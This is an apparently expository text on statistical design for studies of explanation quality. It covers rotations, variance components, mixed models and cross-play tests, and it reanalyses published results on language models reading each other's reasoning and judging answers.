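A message belongs to one explainer and one item, so the message is a factor nested in both. The model from the first section gains a term for it:

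Y(e, r, i, m) = μ + E(e) + R(r) + ER(e, r) + I(i) + M(m within e and i) + ε

M is how much better or worse message *m* works than the same explainer's other messages on average, after allowing for the difficulty of the item. If every explainer writes only one message per item, researchers cannot tell from M whether an explainer handles that item badly in general or produced one bad message. A second message for at least some items separates these possibilities. Researchers can ask a language model to explain the item again, or ask a human analyst to write a fresh explanation a week later. Erasure always gives the same five words for the same review, so methods like it don't need a second message.

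### Collecting the messages

Human explainers need particular care because they vary widely. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, the human explanations came from a pool of 40 people, so the condition measures the pool as a whole and provides little information about any one person. In *Bothered by Abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts explaining how to wire an electronic circuit gave novices more abstract and fewer concrete instructions than beginners did. If a study's only human explainers are experts, researchers could mistake the effect of abstract language for an effect of human explanation. It would be better to include several experts and several beginners, since a single expert may write badly.

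Researchers should also collect all the messages before any receiver in the study sees one, and keep the bad ones. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, by Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), a receiver influenced the sample. Three language models, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, turned the output of explanation methods into ordinary prose, and a verifier model accepted or rejected each text. Sampling for each explainer was set to stop after 1,000 acceptances or 200 rejections, and all three reached 200 rejections first. This left 940 messages from gpt-oss, 720 from DeepSeek and 459 from Qwen. Mermigkis and colleagues then checked the messages by hand and found errors in 22, 32.5 and 41 percent of them respectively.

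The verifier that ended the sampling seems to have differed between explainers. In the published counts, Qwen rejected exactly 200 of gpt-oss's messages, and gpt-oss rejected exactly 200 each of DeepSeek's and Qwen's. DeepSeek was far more lenient, rejecting only 32 of gpt-oss's messages and 7 of Qwen's. If DeepSeek's verdicts had determined when sampling stopped, it would have continued to 1,000 acceptances, which would have taken about 1,035 messages from gpt-oss and 1,015 from Qwen. The size of each explainer's sample therefore depended on the verifier as well as the explainer.

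This probably did little harm to the error rates, because Mermigkis and colleagues kept the rejected messages. Passing only the accepted messages on to further readers would have been much worse. Of the messages gpt-oss accepted, 10.2 percent of DeepSeek's and 6.9 percent of Qwen's contained errors. Qwen made more errors than DeepSeek before this filter but would look more accurate after it, because gpt-oss rejected 90 percent of Qwen's faulty messages and only 77 percent of DeepSeek's.

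The same study shows a danger of leaving some pairs out. Mermigkis and colleagues did not let any model verify its own messages, because it might favour its own text or share its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of messages that each verifier classified correctly.

| Explainer | Verifier gpt-oss | Verifier Qwen | Verifier DeepSeek | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | – | 95.2 | 76.3 | 85.7 |
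| DeepSeek | 90.0 | 81.8 | – | 85.9 |
| Qwen | 89.5 | – | 59.3 | 74.4 |

When a design has empty cells, researchers should compare explainers only through the receivers they share. Qwen judged messages from both DeepSeek and gpt-oss, and was 13 points more accurate on gpt-oss's. The two models' messages were equally easy to verify on average, but the average for DeepSeek's messages left out DeepSeek itself, by far the weakest verifier, which judged every model's messages except its own.

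### A rotation for four explainers and forty items

People remember. Someone who has read A's explanation of a loan application brings that knowledge to B's explanation of the same application, so each person can meet an item only once. A full crossing of explainers and items therefore needs several people, each of whom reads a different part of it. A *rotation* (statisticians also call the pattern a Latin square) arranges this fairly. With four explainers and forty items, the researchers divide the items into four blocks and build four lists:

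| | Items 1–10 | Items 11–20 | Items 21–30 | Items 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | A | B | C | D |
| List 2 | B | C | D | A |
| List 3 | C | D | A | B |
| List 4 | D | A | B | C |

Every list contains all forty items and ten messages from each explainer. Across the four lists, every explainer explains every item. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose twenty items on which the target was right and twenty on which it was wrong, and divide them at random into four blocks with five of each kind.
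2. Have all four explainers explain all forty items, which gives 160 messages.
3. Build the four lists.
4. Assign lay readers to the lists at random and in equal numbers, then do the same for the experts.
5. Shuffle the order of the forty messages separately for each reader.
6. Give every language model all 160 messages, each in a new conversation.

Suppose 24 lay readers take part, six for each list. Each makes 40 judgements, 960 in all, so six readers judge each of the 160 combinations of item and explainer. Twelve experts, three for each list, make 480 judgements, or three per combination. Each explainer therefore receives 240 judgements from lay readers and 120 from experts on the same 40 items.

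The rotation also prevents differences in skill between readers from distorting the comparison of explainers. A careless reader lowers the scores of all four explainers, since each supplied ten of that reader's messages. When every reader sees only one explainer, a few careless readers can make that explainer look bad. If individual skill had a standard deviation of 10 points, chance differences in who was recruited would typically produce a gap of almost 4 points between the average scores of two groups of 15 readers.

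A language model does not need the rotation, because a new conversation carries nothing over from the previous one. Researchers can therefore show it all four explanations of an item, each in a new conversation, and repeat each call if its answers vary. Six calls per message produce 960 judgements, as many as the 24 lay readers make, but they all come from one receiver. They measure how consistent that model is, not how another model would answer.

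The no-explanation control can enter the rotation as a fifth "explainer". The researchers then need five blocks of eight items and five lists. With 25 lay readers, they obtain 1,000 judgements, five for each of the 200 explainer-item combinations. The baseline then comes from the same people who read the explanations, as the gain scores in the previous section require.

Forty messages may be too many for one sitting. Pafla and colleagues' participants took a median of 22 minutes over eight passages, although they also had to rate each explanation. At that pace, forty passages would take nearly two hours. Each reader can take half a list, with five messages from each explainer. Recruiting 48 lay readers instead of 24 then keeps the number of judgements the same.

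### What readers carry from one message to the next

Shuffling spreads tiredness and practice evenly over the explainers, but readers may still learn how an explainer writes. After a few messages from erasure, a reader might notice that it tends to drop the word "not" and start to allow for that. Readers may also learn about the target. If one of A's messages reveals that the classifier relies heavily on income, the reader can use this on a later application that B explains, and B's score will then include the effect of A's message.

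Researchers can reduce both kinds of learning by not telling readers whether their answers were correct, and can measure what remains by comparing each explainer's scores early and late in the session. If B scores much higher when A's messages come first, the comparison between A and B is unreliable. The researchers should then give each reader messages from only one explainer, which requires many more readers.

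Some studies are meant to capture the effects of learning. A doctor who uses the same diagnostic system every day will get to know its explanations, and ten scattered messages don't reproduce that experience well. A study of experienced users should give each person a long run of messages from one explainer and test them at the end. Readers are then nested in explainers, so the study has to rely on random assignment and larger groups, rather than rotation, to limit the risk of mistaking differences between readers for differences between explainers.

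Explainers that adapt to their audience create a different problem. A language model might tell lay readers that "the bank worried about your income" and give experts a list of feature weights. If each group sees only its own version, a gap between the groups could come from the readers or from the texts. Researchers should ask each explainer for a version for each audience and give both versions to both groups. Four explainers and two versions make eight conditions, so the forty items divide into eight blocks of five. The 24 lay readers still make 960 judgements, but now only three for each of the 320 messages.

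Conversation is the most extreme form of adaptation, because each message answers one reader's question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts gave every participant a different explanation, so the explanations were nested in individual readers. Researchers can cross such messages with new readers by saving the transcripts and showing them to those readers. But the new readers didn't ask the questions, so the result measures the effect of the conversation's text and leaves out any effect of taking part.

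A design is also no longer crossed if the receiver is trained separately for each explainer, as with Treviso and Martins' simple models. To avoid this, researchers can train one receiver on messages from all the explainers, or from none of them, and then leave it unchanged throughout the study. Prompts can cause a milder version of the problem, since placing ten solved examples of A's messages before the question prepares a language model for A in particular. The examples should therefore be the same in every condition, as should the practice example in the instructions for human readers.

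### More readers or more messages

Recruiting more readers, the usual response when a study is too imprecise, reduces only the uncertainty that comes from readers. Levine et al. used the judgements of their 50 participants to simulate thousands of lie-detection experiments of different sizes, and recorded how much the average accuracy varied between experiments.

| Senders | Judges | Judgements | Standard deviation of average accuracy (points) |
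|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 |

With one sender, using ten times as many judges made an experiment's result only slightly more stable. About one experiment in twenty would still miss the true average of 55 percent by more than 12 points. With twenty senders and only fifty judges, that margin falls to about 4 points. Levine et al. recommend at least 500 judgements and at least 20 senders with 50 judges, and they advise against designs in which each judge makes only one judgement. These numbers suit lie detection, where judges barely differ. Readers of explanations probably vary more, and the simulations also reused the same 50 people many times.

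The same arithmetic applies to the rotation. Item difficulty cancels out when two explainers explain the same items, and reader skill cancels out when every reader sees both equally often. What remains is the variation between messages and the chance in single judgements:

SE = √[ 2 (σ²_M / m + σ²_ε / n) ]

SE is the standard error of the difference between two explainers, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of messages and judgements for each explainer. Suppose that messages have a standard deviation σ_M of 20 points and single judgements a standard deviation σ_ε of 45 points. For lay readers in the rotation, SE = √[2 (400/40 + 2,025/240)] = 6.1 points. A 95 percent interval would extend about 12 points on either side of the estimated difference.

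| Plan | Messages per explainer | Lay readers | Judgements per explainer | SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation as above | 40 | 24 | 240 | 6.1 |
| Twice the readers | 40 | 48 | 480 | 5.3 |
| Twice the items | 80 | 24 | 240 | 5.2 |
| A hundred times the readers | 40 | 2,400 | 24,000 | 4.5 |
| Few items, many readers | 4 | 240 | 240 | 14.7 |

In the plan with twice the items, each reader still reads only forty of the eighty, so the readers' work does not increase, and precision improves slightly more than it would with twice the readers. With forty messages per explainer, adding readers cannot bring the standard error below 4.5 points, because they would all read the same forty messages. The plan with four items and 240 readers is the least precise. If messages differed less than assumed here, extra items would help less, so the pilot should provide a rough estimate of σ_M before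 anyone fixes the final numbers.

In the invented study, lay readers trail experts by 30 points with explainer A and by 6 with explainer B, so the interaction between explainer and receiver is 24 points. If each message is equally good or bad for both groups, variation between messages cancels out of this comparison, and only variation between judgements contributes to the standard error. With 240 lay and 120 expert judgements per explainer, the standard error is √[2 × 2,025 × (1/240 + 1/120)] = 7.1 points. The rotation would therefore probably detect an interaction of 24 points but could easily miss one of 10.

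Adding readers does help here, and adding experts helps most because they are the smallest group. Twelve more experts would reduce the standard error to 5.8 points, whereas 24 more lay readers would reduce it only to 6.5.

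## Splitting the variation between explainer, receiver and pairing

With two explainers and two kinds of receiver, a researcher can read the result directly from the four scores. Five explainers and five receivers produce 25 scores and 25 interaction values, too many to interpret one at a time. *Analysis of variance* summarizes them in three figures: how much of the variation in scores is associated with the explainer, how much with the receiver, and how much is left for the pairing.

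### Five models that read each other's reasoning

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* includes a complete table of this kind. The five models range from Nemotron, with 1.5 billion parameters, to QwQ and DAPO, with 32 billion each. Each model wrote a chain of thought for the same 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculating clinical values from patients' notes. To limit answer leakage, the researchers had another model delete every sentence that stated the answer. They then put each chain of thought where the receiving model's own reasoning would normally go and asked the receiver for its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with explainers in rows and receivers in columns.

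| | Nemotron | OpenThinker | GPT-OSS | QwQ | DAPO | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23.4 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39.4 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 37.0 |
| DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 38.2 |
| Mean | 25.2 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

The study also had human readers, but their ratings can't be added to the table as a sixth receiver because the readers did a different task. Fifteen researchers in computer science or health care each saw five problems with four chains of thought: one from GPT-OSS, one from DAPO and two that combined sentences from several models. They rated how clear and easy to follow the reasoning was, because many of them lacked the medical knowledge to solve the problems. They rated DAPO's reasoning 1.16 points clearer than GPT-OSS's on a five-point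 scale, but the five models did slightly better with GPT-OSS's reasoning.

### Three sums of squares

The researchers did not split the variation in their table, so the following figures are new arithmetic on their published accuracies.

The grand mean is 32.48. Nemotron's average as an explainer is 9.08 points below it, OpenThinker's is 8.08 below, and those of GPT-OSS, QwQ and DAPO are 6.92, 4.52 and 5.72 above. To measure how much the explainers differ, square these effects, add them up, and multiply by five because each average covers five cells:

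5 × (9.08² + 8.08² + 6.92² + 4.52² + 5.72²) = 1,244

The same calculation for the receivers, using the column means, gives:

5 × (7.28² + 0.48² + 1.72² + 2.32² + 3.72²) = 377

The *remainder* comes from the interaction values. The main effects predict that OpenThinker will score 32.5 − 9.1 − 0.5 = 22.9 percent with Nemotron's reasoning. It scored 15 percent, so the interaction value is −7.9, the largest in the table. The squares of all 25 interaction values add up to 271.

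These three sums of squares add up to 1,892, which is also what one gets by squaring each cell's distance from the grand mean and adding the results. The explainers therefore account for 66 percent of the variation, the receivers for 20 percent and the remainder for 14 percent. (With proportions instead of percentages, the sums are 0.124, 0.038 and 0.027, and the shares are the same.)

### How the shares depend on the scoring

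The explainers' 66 percent partly reflects how good each model is at medical calculation, so it doesn't show that poor explanations cause most failures on these problems. The accuracies count correct answers, whether or not the receiver understood the explanation. GPT-OSS scored 45 percent when it had to answer without any reasoning, but only 24 percent with reasoning from Nemotron, which scored 14 percent. GPT-OSS may have scored lower because it followed Nemotron's reasoning faithfully to the same wrong answer. Some of this must have happened, because shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25 to as much as 66 percent, including agreement on wrong answers.

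The same study provides the data for three other versions of the calculation, and the shares change greatly.

| Scores | Explainer (%) | Receiver (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench, stated answers removed | 66 | 20 | 14 |
| MedCalc-Bench, stated answers left in | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| MedCalc-Bench, gain over no reasoning | 31 | 62 | 7 |
| Instruction Induction, stated answers removed | 16 | 55 | 29 |

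When the researchers left the stated answers in, the receivers' share of the variation fell to 3 percent. Any receiver can copy an answer, so each receiver's accuracy was close to that of the explainer whose reasoning it read. Researchers who didn't control for this leakage would have concluded that it hardly matters who reads the explanation.

The third row subtracts each receiver's score without any reasoning, which was 10 percent for Nemotron, 18 for OpenThinker, 45 for GPT-OSS, 36 for QwQ and 38 for DAPO. The explainer and remainder sums stay at 1,244 and 271, but the receiver sum rises from 377 to 2,505 because the receivers had fairly similar final scores but very different baselines. On average, the chains of thought raised Nemotron's score by 15 points and lowered GPT-OSS's by 11. Each baseline comes from only 100 answers, so chance also contributes to the receiver sum.

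In Instruction Induction, a model sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and describes the rule that connects them. It is scored on how close its description comes to the intended rule. More than half of the test's 29 percent remainder comes from one cell, in which OpenThinker scored 0.46 with its own reasoning. With the stated answers left in, the score in that cell was 0.57, in line with its neighbours, so the remainder is poor evidence of a general problem with pairing. Researchers should look at the individual interaction values before interpreting a large remainder.

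### From sums of squares to variance components

The shares describe only these 25 cells. To estimate how much explainers vary in general, researchers need to allow for chance, because the row means would differ a little even if all explainers were equally good.

They start by dividing each sum of squares by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of values that are free to vary. The five explainer effects must sum to zero, so four are free, and the same is true of the receivers. The remainder has 4 × 4 = 16. The results are called *mean squares*. If the explainers and receivers are random samples, statistical theory gives the average value that each mean square would have over many repetitions of the study:

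- explainer: σ²_rem + n_R σ²_E
- receiver: σ²_rem + n_E σ²_R
- remainder: σ²_rem = σ²_ER + σ²_noise

Here σ²_E, σ²_R and σ²_ER are the variance components for explainers, receivers and their interaction, n_E and n_R are the numbers of explainers and receivers, and σ²_noise is the chance variation in one cell's score. The explainer mean square includes σ²_rem because the remainder does not average out completely over five receivers. Subtracting the remainder mean square and dividing by five gives an estimate for σ²_E of (311.0 − 17.0) / 5 = 58.8.

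| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 1,244 | 4 | 311.0 | 58.8 | 7.7 |
| Receiver | 377 | 4 | 94.3 | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| Remainder | 271 | 16 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 4.1 |

Going by the standard deviations, a typical explainer is about 8 points better or worse than average, and a typical receiver about 4 points better or worse.

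### Is the remainder an interaction?

The remainder contains both the interaction and chance variation, and a table with one score per cell can't separate them. But researchers can roughly estimate the chance variation. If a pair has a true success rate of 30 percent on 100 independent problems, its score has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.0021, or 21 squared percentage points. The average variance over the 25 cells is 21.2. This is more than the remainder of 17.0, so the estimate of σ²_ER is 17.0 − 21.2 = −4.2.

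The estimate of a variance can be negative, even though a variance cannot, because the estimate is a difference between two uncertain figures. A negative estimate usually means that the true component is small or that the study measured it badly. Researchers normally report it as zero, but this doesn't prove that the effect is absent.

Here, 21.2 is also too high an estimate of chance, because every cell used the same problems and some were easier than others. A problem that is easy for everyone, with one explainer's reasoning or for one receiver raises all the cells concerned together and does not add to the remainder. The published table does not show how much this lowers the estimate. If chance contributed less than about 10.3, roughly half of 21.2, a remainder of 17.0 would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The table therefore neither establishes an interaction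 nor rules one out.

Researchers could settle much of this with the answers to individual problems. If DAPO really is good at using Nemotron's reasoning, it should have an advantage on many of the 100 problems, and researchers can compare its average advantage with the variation from problem to problem. They would still need to run the same combination of explainer, receiver and problem more than once to distinguish a three-way interaction from chance, such as when a receiver misreads one explainer on one particular problem.

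Repeated runs are easy to collect with language models, but researchers have to check that the runs are separate. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran every judgement three times and found at first that 99.8 percent of the repeats were identical to the last character. The service that passed his requests to the models had been returning stored responses, which made the models look almost perfectly consistent. Human readers remember their earlier answers, so studies with people need several readers of the same kind instead of repeated runs, such as the six lay readers per message in the rotation design.

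### What five explainers can tell us about others

Variance components are very uncertain when a study has few explainers. With four degrees of freedom, the 95 percent interval for the explainer component of 58.8 runs from about 19 to 510. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 to 23 points, compared with 2 to 12 points for receivers. These intervals overlap so much that we cannot conclude from this study that explainers in general vary more than receivers, although they did among these five models. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the five models are a random sample with normally distributed effects.

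Even in Anand's study, which had 42 systems in the explainer role, the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate.

Comparisons between the particular explainers tested are much more precise. The standard error of the difference between two rows of the MedCalc-Bench table is √(2 × 17.0 / 5) = 2.6 points, so a gap of about 5.5 points or more is statistically significant. By this threshold, GPT-OSS, QwQ and DAPO are better explainers than Nemotron and OpenThinker on these 100 problems, but the order within each group is uncertain. With five explainers, reporting the five effects with their standard errors and treating the variance component as a rough guide is therefore better.

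### How many receivers a comparison needs

Researchers can use variance components to predict how precise a different study would be, which is the main purpose of generalizability theory. They first choose an *object of measurement*, the thing the study is meant to compare, which here is the explainer. Receivers, items and runs are then *facets*, conditions of measurement that could have been different. After estimating the components from a first study, researchers calculate how the error would change with more levels of each facet.

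Anand used the theory to study language models as judges of other models' answers. In terms of an explanation study, the systems that write the answers correspond to explainers and the judges to receivers. He had nine judges score the answers from 0 to 5, and collected about 350,000 judgements in all. With the letters changed to match, his formula for the error in an explainer's average score is:

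σ²_error = σ²_EI / n_I + σ²_ER / n_R + σ²_ERI / (n_I n_R) + σ²_ε / (n_I n_R n_K)

The numbers of items, receivers and runs are n_I, n_R and n_K. The component σ²_EI measures how much an explainer's success depends on the item, σ²_ERI is the interaction of all three, and σ²_ε is the variation between runs. This error includes only variation that can change the comparison between explainers, so it leaves out item difficulty that affects all explainers equally.

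Every term except σ²_ER / n_R has the number of items in its denominator. A study with a single receiver can thus use thousands of items and still not know whether explainer A is better than B or merely suits that receiver. The *generalizability coefficient* expresses this as a number from 0 to 1:

Eρ² = σ²_E / (σ²_E + σ²_error)

With one receiver and unlimited items, it can't exceed σ²_E / (σ²_E + σ²_ER). If the whole remainder in the MedCalc-Bench table were interaction, this ceiling would be 58.8 / (58.8 + 17.0) = 0.78 with one receiver and 0.95 with five. If the remainder were all chance, the ceiling would be 1 in both cases. So the number of receivers a future study needs depends on how much of the remainder is interaction, which the table doesn't show.

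Anand found that the ceiling depends strongly on which receivers the researcher includes. For questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones. With thirty questions, a study would need 25 judges from the wider set to reach a coefficient of 0.8, but only five from the narrower set. Including an outdated language model among the receivers in an explanation study could inflate the interaction in the same way.

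The size of the interaction also depends on the task. When Anand asked four judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, the interaction almost disappeared and the ceiling rose to 0.99, although that test covered only 11 systems. But the comparisons introduced a new bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so researchers who ask receivers to choose between two possible outputs should balance the order.

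His 42 systems were 14 models, each with three different prompts. On MT-Bench, the prompts accounted for 56 percent of the variation between systems. If each explainer in a study is a different model with its own prompt, more than half of an apparent difference between models could come from the prompts. Researchers could measure how much does by giving every model the same two or three prompts.

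### A table with a clear interaction

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides a contrast to the MedCalc-Bench table. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and the same five models, acting as judges, scored every answer from 1 to 10. The paper analyses each answering model separately, so it does not estimate an interaction between answering model and judge, but its published averages can be used to do so. By the same arithmetic as before, the answering models account for 43 percent of the variation, the judges for 35 percent and the remainder for 22 percent.

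This remainder, with a mean square of 0.33, is far too large to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues estimate that single scores have a residual variance of 0.93 on average. Even if the ten answers to each question counted as only one, chance would contribute 0.93 / 80 = 0.012, about 1/28 of the remainder.

The interaction largely reflects one judge, Qwen, which did not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Qwen, the weakest of the five models, gave all five nearly the same average score, between 7.87 and 8.02, while the averages Claude gave ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. Qwen's column alone contributes 40 percent of the remainder. An explanation study would show the same pattern if one group of receivers ignored the messages. Their scores would be about the same for every explainer, while the other groups' scores would vary. The interaction would be large even though no particular explainer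 suited the inattentive group badly.

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted reliable averages without paying for every judge to score every answer. Their solution resembles the rotation design, with judges taking turns so that each scores the same number of answers. In simulations with five judgements per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best 51 percent of the time. When the five judges took turns, this fell to 20 percent at the same cost.

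### When the same people play both parts

Explainers and receivers are usually different people or models, but in the MedCalc-Bench table the same five models serve as both. Psychologists handle this case with the *social relations model*, which David Kenny developed for studies in which group members judge one another. It divides each judgement into a *perceiver* effect (how this person sees others in general), an effect of the person perceived (how others see them in general) and a *relationship* effect (what remains for that particular pair). These correspond to the receiver, explainer and interaction effects, respectively.

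The balance between the three depends heavily on what people judge. In *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships in the laboratory*, 49 percent of the variance in how much people liked each other was relationship variance. For attractiveness and assertiveness, 27 percent of the variance came from the person perceived, which the researchers considered relatively large. If a pair makes only one judgement, relationship variance also includes chance variation, as the remainder does in the MedCalc-Bench table.

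The social relations model also estimates whether a person's explainer and receiver effects are correlated. In the MedCalc-Bench table, the models whose reasoning helped most also tended to make the best use of other models' reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Five models are too few to rely on that figure, but a common cause is plausible, since a model that is good at medical calculation can both write sound reasoning and recover from another model's errors. The cells in which a model reads its own reasoning need separate treatment, because they are self-play and the other cells are cross-play.

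Studies using the model have also produced the most direct evidence that some human senders and receivers suit each other. *Dyadic Effects in Nonverbal Communication* (Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues, 2006) studied how accurately people read each other's nonverbal expressions of emotion. It used a block round robin, in which group members judge each other and judgements within subgroups can be compared with judgements between them. Some pairs were consistently more or less accurate than the skills of the two people would predict. These pair effects were about as large as the differences between individuals in how well they perceive emotion, and they generally appeared in judgements across genders and across two cultural groups.

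Elfenbein and colleagues called their findings preliminary and the first reported evidence of such effects. Unlike the questionnaires in the empathic accuracy studies described earlier, the social relations model picks up any way two people suit each other, even if nobody thought to measure it. But researchers who find a relationship effect still have to work out why those two people understood each other.

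### A model for single answers

Analysis of variance works well on a complete table of averages, but real studies have missing answers, several readers in each group and answers that are either right or wrong. A *mixed logistic model* can use the individual answers directly. It is mixed because it contains both fixed and random factors, and logistic because it predicts the *log-odds* of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. A probability of 50 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 80 percent to log-odds of 1.39.

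For the rotation design, with several explainers and with lay and expert readers, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + E(e) + R(r) + ER(e, r) + P(j) + EP(e, j) + I(i) + RI(r, i) + M(m) + RM(r, m)

| Term | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall level, in log-odds | fixed |
| E(e) | Effect of explainer *e* | fixed |
| R(r) | Effect of receiver group *r*, such as lay readers | fixed |
| ER(e, r) | Interaction of explainer and group | fixed |
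| P(j) | How good reader *j* is compared with others in the same group | random |
| EP(e, j) | How much better or worse reader *j* does with explainer *e* in particular | random |
| I(i) | How easy item *i* is | random |
| RI(r, i) | How much easier item *i* is for group *r* in particular | random |
| M(m) | How good message *m* is compared with the explainer's others | random |
| RM(r, m) | How much better message *m* works for group *r* in particular | random |

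There is no separate noise term. The model predicts a probability, and the chance in a single answer follows from that probability.

Without random terms such as EP and RM, the model's estimates would look more certain than they are. In the rotation, each reader answers ten questions about each explainer's messages. If one expert finds explainer A's style confusing, all ten answers suffer, and a model without EP would count them as ten independent pieces of evidence that A is bad for experts. RM prevents the same mistake with messages. If three of A's messages use a technical term that lay readers don't know, and six lay readers see each message, there could be 18 wrong answers from only three messages. The researchers' significance tests on the human ratings of the chains of thought have the same problem, because they count 375 pairs of ratings from only 15 people.

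In R, a programming language for statistics, the widely used lme4 package can fit the model with one command:

```
glmer(correct ~ explainer * group + (explainer | reader)
      + (group | item) + (group | message), family = binomial)
```

The part `explainer * group` contains the two main effects and their interaction. Each bracket adds a random effect and lets it vary. For example, `(explainer | reader)` adds an effect for each reader that can vary by explainer, so it covers both P and EP. To test the interaction, researchers refit the model with `explainer + group` in place of `explainer * group` and check whether the fit is significantly worse.

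The rotation described earlier produces 1,440 judgements from 36 readers, which may be too few to estimate all the random terms. If the software fails to find a solution, researchers can remove terms whose variance is close to zero. They should remove EP and RM last, because the test of the interaction depends on them. When the explainers or receivers are a sample from a larger class, their effects are random too, and the model estimates variance components in log-odds, which don't divide neatly into percentages as sums of squares do. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this family would suit their bounded scores better, but they kept the simpler one because their formulas depend on it.

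### An interaction on one scale and none on another

The choice between percentages and log-odds can decide whether there is an interaction at all. Suppose that lay readers and experts achieve these scores with two explainers:

| | Lay readers | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer C | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Explainer D | 80% | 94% | 14 points |

Experts have a much smaller advantage with D than with C in percentage points, which is an interaction, but in log-odds the interaction is zero apart from rounding. The odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 for lay readers with C, 4 to 1 for both experts with C and lay readers with D, and about 16 to 1 for experts with D. Expertise therefore multiplies the odds by four with either explainer, and moving from C to D multiplies them by four for either group. The corresponding log-odds are 0, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.75.

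Neither result is wrong. A hospital that wants to know how many more patients would understand a new kind of explanation needs percentage points. A researcher who suspects that an explainer suits one group badly has more reason to use log-odds, which are less sensitive to ceiling effects. As with normalized gains, researchers should choose the scale in advance and report whether the interaction appears on only one scale.

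Some interactions remain on any scale that gives higher percentages higher scores. In the invented study of explainers A and B, B is better for lay readers (70 percent against 50) and A is better for experts (80 against 76). Every such scale keeps both orders. In log-odds, for example, B leads by 0.85 among lay readers and A leads by 0.23 among experts.

But the scores have to show that the order reverses. With the message and judgement variation assumed for the rotation, and 120 expert judgements per explainer, A's 4-point lead among experts has a standard error of 7.3 points. B could easily have a small true lead among experts, and then a different scale might remove the interaction. The study would need many more experts, and more messages for them to read, to be confident that A is the better explainer for experts.

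## Testing explainers with partners they were not trained with

In five cells of the MedCalc-Bench table, a model reads its own reasoning. A high score there could mean that the reasoning is clear in general, or only to the model that wrote it. The same doubt arises whenever researchers train an explainer and a receiver together, because the pair may settle on a code that nobody else can read. Researchers in *emergent communication*, the study of how artificial agents develop their own signals, test for this by pairing each agent with a partner it was not trained with.

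### Twenty-four perfect codes

Most of this research uses a version of David Lewis's signalling game. A sender sees something the receiver cannot and sends a signal. The receiver acts on the signal, and both earn a reward if the action fits what the sender saw. Suppose a drone sees whether a goal lies to the north, east, south or west, and can send one of four symbols to a vehicle on the ground. At first the symbols mean nothing, so the drone sends them at random and the vehicle guesses. Training then strengthens whichever choices happen to earn a reward.

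There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to give each direction its own symbol, and all of them work perfectly if both agents use the same one. A second pair that starts from different random settings will therefore probably arrive at a different code. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) points out that reordering the symbols and adapting the receiver to match would leave the rewards unchanged but make both agents incompatible with the original pair.

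Here are three invented codes that separate pairs might have learned:

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Pair 2 | B | A | C | D |
| Pair 3 | B | C | D | A |

Each sender can be tested with each receiver. The table gives the percentage of directions that the receiver gets right.

| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
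| Sender 2 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Sender 3 | 0 | 25 | 100 |

The diagonal cells are *self-play*, in which agents meet the partner they trained with. The others are *cross-play*, in which they meet a partner from another training run. With *n* pairs and a score Y(i, j) for sender *i* with receiver *j*:

self-play = (1/n) Σᵢ Y(i, i)

cross-play = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ Y(i, j), over all i ≠ j

gap = self-play − cross-play

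Here self-play is 100 percent and cross-play is 25 percent, a gap of 75 points. A receiver who guessed would also get 25 percent. Cross-play typically matches guessing, because two randomly chosen codes for the same number of meanings agree on one meaning on average.

The gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal averages is an interaction between sender and receiver. Each sender and each receiver appears once on the diagonal and as often as the others off it, so a good sender raises both averages by the same amount and the main effects cancel. In this example it would be wrong to blame the senders or the receivers for the failures, since each is perfect with its own partner.

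The wider problem is *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents must cooperate with independently trained partners the first time they meet. Bullard and colleagues, who credit Hu et al. (2020) with formalizing this problem, applied it to communication, using simulated bodies that signalled ten meanings by moving their joints. Some meanings were much more common than others, and movement used energy, so agents that had never met could in principle both choose the lowest-energy movement for the most common meaning.

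In practice they did not find this solution. Pairs communicated almost perfectly in self-play and poorly in cross-play. The researchers then trained an outside observer on many senders and tested it on new ones. It was right about 34 percent of the time, no better than if it had always named the most common meaning. It reached about 61 percent when the senders had first practised saving energy and the observer saw only the energy of each movement. Even then, the researchers had to tell the observer which feature of the message mattered.

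### What relabelling can repair

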